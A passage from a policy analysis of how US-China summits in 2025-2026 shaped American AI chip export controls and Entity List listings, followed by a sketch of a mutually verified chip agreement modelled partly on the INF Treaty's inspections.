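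The AI agreements concern safety and accidents. An incident channel could help if an AI system caused harm across borders, but American officials would not learn from it where a chip is or who is using it.

### Holding back before a meeting

The best evidence that an upcoming summit delays new measures comes from the months before the Beijing summit. In February 2026, unnamed sources told Reuters that the Trump administration had shelved several technology measures before the visit, then planned for April. The Standard's *Trump pauses China tech bans ahead of Xi summit* lists among them a ban on China Telecom's American operations, limits on Chinese equipment in American data centres, and proposed bans on TP-Link routers and Chinese electric trucks. Two of the sources said that after the Busan truce, managers had told the Commerce office responsible for foreign technology threats to "focus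 on Iran and Russia". Commerce replied that it was actively using its powers against such threats.

Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, said she would not expect new controls before the visit, because Beijing understands "stabilization" to mean no more export controls. The shelved measures mostly concerned Chinese products and services in the United States, but the same caution affected the Entity List. Reuters' *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) reports that an interagency committee had approved the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for the list in 2025, but Commerce had not published the additions. Officials had also identified dozens of Chinese companies that sold restricted NVIDIA chips to Chinese universities but were not on the list either.

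Anyone can confirm the gap in the Federal Register. It began in October 2025 and was still continuing in June 2026, making it the longest in more than a decade. The explanation comes from unnamed sources, who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly answer Reuters' questions about the delay.

| Date | American measure | Outcome | Evidence |
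|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telecoms networks | Paused | CSIS analysts' account |
| By February 2026 | Bans on Chinese telecoms services, routers and trucks | Shelved | Unnamed sources |
| October 2025 to November 2026 | Additions to the Entity List | None for more than a year | Federal Register; motive from unnamed sources |
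| 31 May 2026 | Guidance on chips for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | Issued two weeks after Beijing | Published guidance |
| 8 June 2026 | Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | Enlarged | Published list |
| October 2026 | Order to federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI | Issued between Washington and Shenzhen | Public order, and MOFCOM's protest |
| 16 November 2026 | Rule on chip rentals and five countries | Issued three days before Shenzhen | Published rule |
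| 23 November 2026 | Entity List entries for Megaspeed and six related companies | Issued four days after Shenzhen | Published rule |

Summits may not have caused the gap in the Entity List, which began around the time of the Busan truce, because officials may have been protecting the truce as a whole. The Financial Times had drawn a more direct connection in July 2025, when it reported that BIS had been under instructions for months to avoid tough moves against China, partly to help Trump secure a meeting with Xi. Reuters' *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal* (2025) relayed the story but could not immediately verify it.

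Other parts of the government were less cautious. On 8 June, the Pentagon added more than 60 companies to its list of Chinese military companies, bringing the total to 188, according to TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026). The list included CXMT, which was still not on the Entity List. The Pentagon's list mainly restricts defence procurement, so Beijing has less reason to cancel a meeting over it. The Federal Communications Commission also restricted Chinese telecoms companies and home routers during the truce, although Commerce had shelved its own measures against both.

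In October, the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using AI products from Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry objected strongly, as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports, but the Shenzhen meeting went ahead.

### How frequent meetings lengthen the wait

Suppose that delaying a control costs b per week in lost enforcement, and that officials would have to wait w weeks for the summit to pass. If they issue the control beforehand, there is a probability q that they lose the whole value of the summit, S. Officials who care about both should wait if

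b × w < q × S

With b = 1, q = 0.1 and S = 50, officials should hold back any control that is ready in the five weeks before a summit. The Beijing and Washington meetings were 19 weeks apart, so this rule would have stopped new controls for about a quarter of that time. The Washington and Shenzhen meetings were only eight weeks apart, so it would have stopped them for more than half of that time. If the leaders met every five weeks, officials following the rule would never issue a control.

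Frequent meetings also make the theory harder to test. Every day between the Washington and Shenzhen summits was within four weeks of one of them, so almost any measure taken that autumn could look like a response to a summit.

### Why the November rule came before Shenzhen

BIS issued the rule on chip rentals as Trump set off for China, and it took effect on the day he met Xi. With the illustrative numbers above, officials would have lost about 0.4 in enforcement by waiting three days, whereas endangering the meeting carried an expected loss of 5. Issuing the rule early made sense only if they saw less than a 1 per cent chance that Xi would call off the meeting, or if they had a reason to want the rule published before it.

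They had at least one such reason at home. Jensen Huang resigned from NVIDIA on 12 November over his relationship with a Megaspeed executive, and critics were accusing the Commerce Department of ignoring smuggling. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) describes the department as scrambling to show that it was cracking down. The rule is 132 pages long, so officials must have drafted most of it before the resignation, and the scandal explains its timing better than its content.

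Trump may also have wanted leverage. Reuters observed that he often threatens or takes action on technology before meeting Chinese leaders, and he could offer to soften a rule already in force. No public account of the Shenzhen meeting suggests that he made such an offer. Publishing the rule before the meeting may even have been less provocative, because issuing it three days afterward would have embarrassed Xi, who had just hosted Trump.

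Whatever the reason, the rule shows that a summit does not always stop new controls. Xi still broke protocol to greet Trump at Shenzhen airport. He was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit and the first three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin, so much of the damage from a cancellation would have fallen on him.

The Megaspeed listing fits the idea of a freeze better, because BIS published it only after Trump left China. It also appears to have ended the gap in additions to the list. But Megaspeed is based in Singapore, and the pressure to act was intense by then, so BIS might have listed it that week even without a summit.

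### Purchases are easier to announce

The White House's main results from Beijing were aircraft and farm sales. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, compares the two governments' summaries and concludes that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. No published account of the three summits includes a promise about end-use visits or the time MOFCOM takes to process a rare-earth licence. Such promises would help officials check compliance but would not make impressive announcements.

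The September results were less commercial and included two institutions, the incident channel and the Board of Trade. Analysts told CBS News and the Associated Press that such working groups could keep disputes from escalating. However, nothing from the Washington summit gave either side a new way to check the other's export controls.

By 21 November, China had still made only a fraction of the farm purchases it had promised other than soybeans, according to AsiaOne. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said that Beijing had learned not to keep a promise all at once: "They'll do it step by step." Beijing can then withhold the rest if Washington adopts another rule like November's, or offer it at the next summit.

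The CSIS analysts think meetings that focus on appearances are a poor place to settle technology policy. Their argument is persuasive for chips, because a useful promise would need technical detail on buyers, quantities and inspections. Leaders can still help by telling their officials to negotiate those details, but neither leader is known to have done so for chips.

### When a leader's word is at stake

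Trump has a personal stake in calling his meetings successful. He described Xi's greeting at the airport as "a big win" before the talks had begun. When a reporter asked after the Beijing summit whether he had raised cyberattacks with Xi, Trump said he had and added, "what they do, we do too". The truce does not cover hacking, but the remark shows how a president who values the relationship can excuse conduct that his intelligence agencies condemn.

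Commerce's delay in listing Megaspeed might be another example. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*, report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick received an intelligence memo about the problem in May, before a trip to China. BIS listed the company six months later. The timing is suggestive, but it does not show that the summit caused the delay.

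Personal commitments do not keep whole governments quiet about breaches. American officials kept complaining about rare earths, both before the September summit and two weeks before Shenzhen. Trump's cabinet can apparently criticise China's performance while he praises Xi.

Beijing has used the leaders' commitments to strengthen its complaints. In Global Times's reports, MOFCOM's June protest about the guidance on foreign subsidiaries did not mention Trump or Xi, but its November protest invoked the "important consensus" between them. The complaint is then about whether Trump kept his word, rather than about a regulation. Outsiders cannot judge whether he did, because neither government has published a consensus on chips.

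### Waiting for the next meeting

China's threat of countermeasures in November came only weeks before another summit. Analysts cited by AsiaOne expected the leaders to leave any further extension of the truce until they met in Miami. Retaliating before then would have risked an arrangement that suits Beijing. Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution told the New York Times that Beijing wanted to prolong "this fragile stability" (quoted in The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade*, 2026).

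An approaching summit has not always led to restraint. In October 2025, Beijing announced its widest rare-earth controls three weeks before the Busan meeting. In August 2026, about seven weeks before Xi went to Washington, it retaliated more mildly against American telecoms restrictions. The approaching visit may have limited the retaliation, or Beijing may have thought a mild response was proportionate.

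The Miami meeting could weaken this restraint if the leaders leave without planning another. The November rule's grace period ends on 17 February, when Chinese companies will start losing access to rented chips. If no summit is planned by then, Beijing will have less to lose by retaliating.

### Divisions in Washington

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for delaying a new control, even though he leads the trade talks with China. On 13 November he said that the Treasury, the departments of State and War, and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). *NVIDIA SCANDAL SPARKS TRUMP CABINET SPLIT* (Catalini and Rugaber) reports that he also said his deputy had been pushing for the listing.

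Curi and Caputo's unnamed sources also say that Bessent confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room in early November, and that Lutnick had spent a year undoing other officials' efforts against Megaspeed because he feared escalating the trade war. Commerce called the story of the confrontation false. Bessent and Lutnick are personal rivals because both wanted to run the Treasury, so neither camp's account of the other's motives is disinterested.

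The Entity List procedure gives Commerce unusual power. Commerce chairs the committee that decides on listings, which includes State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, and it also publishes the decisions. If the committee approves adding a company and Commerce does not publish the decision, the company stays off the list and nobody has to explain why. China's government cannot tell from the Federal Register whether Washington is holding back a listing as a concession or has not finished its work.

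According to Commerce's statement, the Treasury and the National Security Council overcame this obstacle for the November rule by writing the text themselves and directing its release. Free Press Journal's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* reports that unnamed sources told CNN that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Greer had also pushed for the rule. But Commerce still has to enforce it. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, notes that the rule gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. He could therefore tighten or relax the rule around later summits without changing its text.

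Congress has less reason to avoid disrupting a summit, since its members do not negotiate with Xi and can gain from looking tough on China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published BIS's chip licences on the day the leaders met in Shenzhen. The defence bill, which contains three chip measures, was heading for passage in December, the month of the Miami meeting. If the bill's block on Blackwell-class sales becomes law, Trump will have one fewer concession to offer Xi.

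NVIDIA wants the opposite. Huang was perhaps the strongest advocate in Washington of selling AI hardware to China, according to The Business Times, and Trump listened to him. BIS issued the November rule four days after Huang resigned, before NVIDIA reinstated him. He might have delayed the rule if he had still been chief executive that week, though the scandal that led to his resignation also made officials so keen to act.

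### What Beijing and its companies want

Chinese technology companies are more eager to buy American chips than their government is to let them. Stan reports that by September, Washington had cleared about ten companies, including the online retailer JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each.

Xi has little reason to use bargaining power on the H200, since Beijing itself keeps most of these chips out. He gains more if Washington refrains from new restrictions on Chinese companies, which would not weaken Beijing's self-reliance policy. In June, experts quoted in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) called the reported delay in listing companies "a positive signal" for relations. Xi's interest in such restraint may help explain why official accounts of the summits hardly mentioned chips, even though chip enforcement seemed to respond to the summits. Trump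 would be embarrassed to announce a promise to hold back new listings, but Beijing could see whether he was keeping it.

### Should security controls be negotiable?

The practical case for bargaining starts with rare earths. A new chip control might reduce American security overall if it led Beijing to cut off rare-earth magnets, because weapons factories could suffer as well as carmakers. Cutler said China's willingness to use this leverage "ties the president's hands". She was explaining the administration's restraint more than defending it, but her explanation also supports trading a chip restriction of modest value for a mineral supply Washington badly needs.

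Huang argues that controls cut American companies off from a huge market and speed up China's development of its own chips. If he is right, a chip restriction loses value as Chinese substitutes improve, and Washington should trade it away while Beijing still wants the product. Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that it may already be too late to do this for older chips.

Opponents think bargaining compromises the controls. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the empty Entity List showed trade policy "overshadowing" a critical security tool. Philip Luck of CSIS compared the list to whack-a-mole, since smugglers keep creating companies and officials have to keep listing them. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, objected that the United States was trying to escape China's hold over rare earths while letting China gain new leverage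 through telecoms networks and data centres.

Some concessions are much harder to reverse than others. Washington can restore a tariff in a day, but it cannot recall 100,000 H200s or erase what Chinese developers learned by using them. Bargaining also weakens the American legal position. The United States tells the World Trade Organization that its chip controls are a matter of national security, a claim that becomes harder to believe each time it trades a control for soybean purchases.

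Negotiating over the chip limits is easier to justify than negotiating over enforcement against companies that evade them. Washington can see what it gives up by raising a performance ceiling and can ask for something specific in return. If it quietly stops listing suspected smugglers, it may get nothing definite in return, and it lowers the expected penalty for future smuggling.

The pause in listings probably did less harm for AI chips than for other technology, because any company with a Chinese parent already needed a licence for advanced chips. Listing CXMT or DeepSeek would mainly have restricted the less advanced goods they could still buy freely. The pause mattered more for intermediaries outside China such as Megaspeed, which could buy advanced chips without a licence if its suppliers believed it was not Chinese and would keep the chips in Southeast Asia.

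## What a mutually verified chip agreement would require

Washington sets its chip limits alone, and its officials can inspect a Chinese data centre only if MOFCOM arranges a visit. Under a mutually verified agreement, both governments would accept limits or duties, and each would have the right to check the other's compliance. Much of the research on how to do this builds on a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit, under which governments would track AI chips and have them save occasional records of their work. Inspectors could then compare those records with what the chips' owner had declared. Researchers have since drafted detailed rules for inspections, but the two governments have been much vaguer.

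### What officials have said

In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a new dialogue would share methods for testing AI and set up the planned incident channel (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Washington had proposed the channel in September but left chip export controls out of it (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

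After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later, neither side had explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The pledge would be very hard to check, since neither army is likely to let the other watch its command systems.

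China's official announcement of the AI dialogue gave no details of its scope, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. Before the Beijing summit, China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, urged the two countries to "check brakes before setting off". His remark is compatible with inspections but does not commit China to any.

People outside government have gone further. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Five days after the Shenzhen summit, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on turning shared AI safety goals into claims that each country could check. The paper cautions that the methods vary in maturity and need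 more testing.

### A hypothetical bargain

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that both sides might gain from verification. If Washington could verify how buyers use exported chips, it could replace country-wide bans with controlled sales, and American companies could earn more without giving up the security aims behind the bans.

Under one possible agreement, Washington would license 200,000 H200s a year. In return, Beijing would let the chips in, declare where they were and admit American inspectors. Beijing would want checks of its own, so its officials could confirm that Washington issued the licences on time, examine the chips for backdoors and visit an agreed number of American data centres.

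Washington would probably have to offer more than access to H200s, because Beijing itself keeps most of them out. Newer chips would be more tempting, but the pending defence bill could block their export.

### The baseline declaration

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed draft of such rules in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of AI that surpasses humans at every cognitive task, but their rules on chips would also suit a much less ambitious agreement.

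Each government would have 120 days to find every chip cluster more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s and bring it into a declared facility. It would also submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and interconnections. Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of 253,440, about one forty-seventh of the threshold in BIS's November rule on rented chips. Two eight-chip H200 servers would fall just below the limit, and adding a third would exceed it.

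The two governments would not need a threshold for licensed H200s, because the exporter could record every serial number. Avellar and Grunewald point out that licence applications and export filings show cumulative shipments, not what a site holds today, so BIS's existing records would not be enough. But BIS already requires some pre-approved foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and the agreement could use the same forms.

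A complete list of chips and their locations would tell the other government how much computing power each company has and which buildings to attack in a war. Each side could instead hand over a sealed register containing only a code for each chip. It would produce the code by running the chip's serial number, its location and a long random number through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that cannot practically be reversed.

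If inspectors picked code 4,017, the host would have to reveal the entry behind it. The inspectors could recompute the code to confirm that nobody had changed the entry since the declaration. The random number would stop them from guessing serial numbers and testing the guesses against the codes. They would still learn the total number of chips, unless the host padded the register with dummy entries.

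A sealed entry may still be false, because sealing proves only that the entry has not been changed. Inspectors could expose a false location by visiting the listed site. They would discover an omission only if they found a chip that the host could not match to a code.

### Keeping the register current

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, governments would update their registers at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for a joint technical body to approve the move. Broken chips would count as working until that body certified their destruction, which would discourage false reports of faults.

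*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates a register of chip owners and locations as feasible within a year. New chips are the easiest to include, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Officials could record the serial numbers of licensed H200s while the chips are in the United States for testing.

Reporting a chip transfer can reveal a company's business plans. If Tencent shipped 5,000 chips to a new site, a rival might infer that it was about to launch a product. The joint body could reduce this risk by keeping the notices confidential and not asking why the chips were moved. The register would still not show who was using the chips.

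### Inspecting chips and their work

Inspectors would check a random sample of the registered chips. If 1 per cent were missing, checking 299 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, whether the register listed 20,000 chips or 600,000. But 1 per cent of 600,000 is 6,000 chips, enough for a serious AI project. For the same chance of detecting 1,000 missing from 600,000, inspectors would have to check about 1,800.

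They would also need the right to conduct challenge inspections, the arms control term for visits to undeclared sites that look suspicious. In the draft treaty, an executive council initially made up of the United States and China approves these visits, and the council's proactive decisions require consensus. If that rule applied to a member's own territory, the member could block the visit. A bargain between two governments would work better if each had an automatic right to a few challenge inspections a year. The small number would limit opportunities for spying.

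Checking what the chips do is harder. Baker and colleagues divide the task into confirming that declared work matches its owner's description and that no undeclared work is taking place. They describe six sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

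An operator could keep a log of its jobs, and inspectors could rerun randomly chosen parts of them in a data centre that both governments trusted. The inspectors would learn whether the results matched without taking away the model or its data. They would then compare the chip-hours used by the verified jobs with the total available. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the verified jobs accounted for 6.5 million, the other 700,000 would be about a quarter of what DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model. The operator would have to show that the chips had been idle during those hours or explain what they had been used for.

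Most of this technology is not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers improve them substantially. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need much less preparation, but they depend on whether employees are willing to talk and how well they can lie.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes a cruder limit that inspectors could check without seeing any code. Operators would divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still run a model to answer users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. This limit would suit the United States better than China, which wants the H200s mainly for training.

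### Questions, deadlines and penalties

Suppose 500 registered chips in Guizhou, in south-western China, stopped responding to location checks, perhaps because of a network fault or because someone had moved them. The agreement would need to name an office in each government that had to answer written questions by a deadline. The operator could first offer limited evidence, such as power records or live video of the racks, but would have to admit inspectors if that did not establish whether the chips were still there.

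Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Washington would then need to prove only that Beijing had refused a visit, not that the chips had gone to the army.

One possible set of penalties would keep disputes within the chip trade:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Late or inaccurate register | Written question and a deadline for correcting it |
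| Missing chips, explanation unproven | No further shipments to that site |
| Confirmed diversion | Smaller quota the following year and a ban on the buyer |
| Refused inspection | No licensed sales until the visit takes place |
| Washington withholds promised licences | China suspends inspections for the same length of time |

The size of the quota cut should depend on how often inspectors detect diversion. If inspectors find a share p of diverted chips, and a diverted chip is worth v times as much to China as a licensed one, Washington would have to cut the quota by at least v/p chips for each diverted chip they find. If they found one in five and both kinds of chip were equally valuable, the minimum cut would be five chips per detected chip. If China's army valued a diverted chip three times as highly as a licensed one, the minimum would be 15.

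### Chips outside the declaration

An agreement on future sales would miss most of the chips already in use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal which building it is in, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the chips.

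Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips is the first part of an agreement to fail as facilities get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can spot. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10,000-chip figure is rough because it rests on a single satellite study, and an owner could hide even a site that large.

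The median estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024 is 140,000. At 1,000 chips per site, they would fill 140 sites, and satellites might miss all of those sites. The owners would have good reason not to declare their chips, because investigators could use a serial number to trace the seller, and the buyer could be added to the Entity List. The United States could offer holders an amnesty for any chip they registered within the first 120 days. This would reward some buyers of smuggled chips, but inspectors would at least learn where those chips were.

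Chips made in China are a bigger problem, since they have no American export record. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, but this was an outside estimate. Inspectors could get a better figure by counting chips as they left the packaging plants. Beijing would probably refuse, because the count would show Washington how quickly China was overcoming the export controls.

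Another method would be to count high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component that advanced AI chips need. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it. If every supplier reported its sales, officials could estimate the maximum number of chips Chinese factories could have built. The method would miss smuggled or stockpiled memory, and it would fail once Chinese companies made enough of their own.

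Even with perfect checks, American chips could indirectly add to the computing power available to China's military. If Alibaba moved its commercial work onto 50,000 licensed H200s, it could free Huawei chips for a military customer without breaking any promise. To limit China's total computing power, an agreement would have to cover Chinese chips too, and Beijing would surely demand comparable information about American production.

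Much of that production is in Taiwan, which Beijing does not recognise as a state. Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent and suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories.

### The precedent of the INF Treaty

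The United States and the Soviet Union faced many of the same questions when they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987. The treaty banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared its missiles and their locations, and the other side checked the declaration.

American teams carried out 114 of these baseline inspections in 60 days and Soviet teams carried out 31, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. Together they recorded 7,681 declared items. A team arrived at an agreed airport and had up to 24 hours to name the site to inspect. The hosts then had nine hours to get it there, which left them little time to hide a missile. By contrast, Chinese companies know about BIS visits in advance. The INF teams also measured sample missiles and used their own figures in later inspections.

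The treaty also protected secrets while allowing permanent monitoring. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still assembled the SS-25, which was legal and looked similar. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how up to 30 Americans could live beside the plant but not enter it. They scanned railcars on the way out to measure the missile inside. An SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and an SS-25's was 3.07 metres, so a 20-centimetre difference could reveal a breach. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened.

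The Soviet Union received equivalent rights at a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, for reciprocity. A chip agreement could borrow both ideas. Inspectors could read serial numbers at the gate without seeing any software, and China could get access to an American site even if the main concern was chips in China.

The comparison with the INF Treaty fails because chips differ from missiles in number, size and ownership. In six months, BIS approved more than 100 times as many chips for China as there were items for INF inspectors to record. A missile needs a launcher and a special vehicle, while a server with eight H200s fits in a van. Once the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed their declared missiles, any SS-20 was evidence of a violation. An H200 would remain legal, and only its location or use could violate a chip agreement.

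Private companies own most AI chips and use them to process their customers' data, whereas governments owned the missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Each country would therefore need a law requiring those companies to admit foreign inspectors. Congress passed such a law in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the agreement covered chips in other countries, such as Malaysia, those countries would also have to consent. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* describes the same difficulty with the INF Treaty, since many of the missiles were in allied countries whose consent the inspectors needed.

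One gap in the treaty resembles the problem of Chinese-made chips. The two sides had to destroy the missiles but could reuse the warheads on weapons the treaty did not cover, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

The treaty's end also shows the limits of procedures for handling complaints. The treaty's Special Verification Commission gave the two governments a place to argue, but it could not make either of them back down. Inspection rights under the treaty expired in 2001. The United States began raising concerns about a new Russian cruise missile in 2013, and Russia repeatedly denied a violation. The United States called a meeting of the commission in October 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The dispute continued until the United States withdrew in August 2019,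 according to the Pentagon's summary of the treaty.

### Would either government let inspectors in?

Sceptics can find plenty of evidence that neither country would accept intrusive verification. China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in 2025 partly because American lawmakers wanted chips to report their location. American cloud companies hold government data and would resist visits from Chinese officials. The AI dialogue is far less intrusive than an inspection, yet the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that it is vulnerable to concerns about intent, access, verification and security.

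Proponents concede much of this. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their proposed treaty does not yet exist. They also see an advantage in gathering chips in declared facilities, where they are easier to monitor and, in a crisis, to strike. A Chinese or American general could see that as a reason to reject the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, but say these may block an agreement before the technical limits do.

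The governments would also have to agree on who would carry out the inspections. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) found that their policy statements differ on the role of bodies such as the United Nations in overseeing AI. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union avoided that dispute by each sending their own inspectors.

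Attitudes to inspection can change quickly, however. The Soviet Union agreed in principle to intrusive inspections at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, and American inspectors arrived less than two years later. But Soviet leaders wanted American missiles out of Europe, and Beijing seems unlikely to accept similarly intrusive inspections for a chip it mostly keeps out of the country.

An agreement that misses some chips could still be useful. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that checks on declared chips cannot reach small secret data centres. But the declared chips would probably include those in all the largest clusters, so a violator would have to use slower, scattered ones. Avellar and Grunewald add that export controls offer a chance to test inspection methods before governments need them for a broader AI agreement. A trial at one data centre in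 each country would put few secrets at risk and could show whether the procedures worked.

The value of a bargain over licensed chips depends on what the US government wants from its export controls. Inspections would help keep those chips away from the Chinese army, which is a gain if the sales are going to happen anyway. But if the aim is to limit China's total computing power, selling 200,000 H200s a year in exchange for inspections would probably do more harm than the inspections could prevent.
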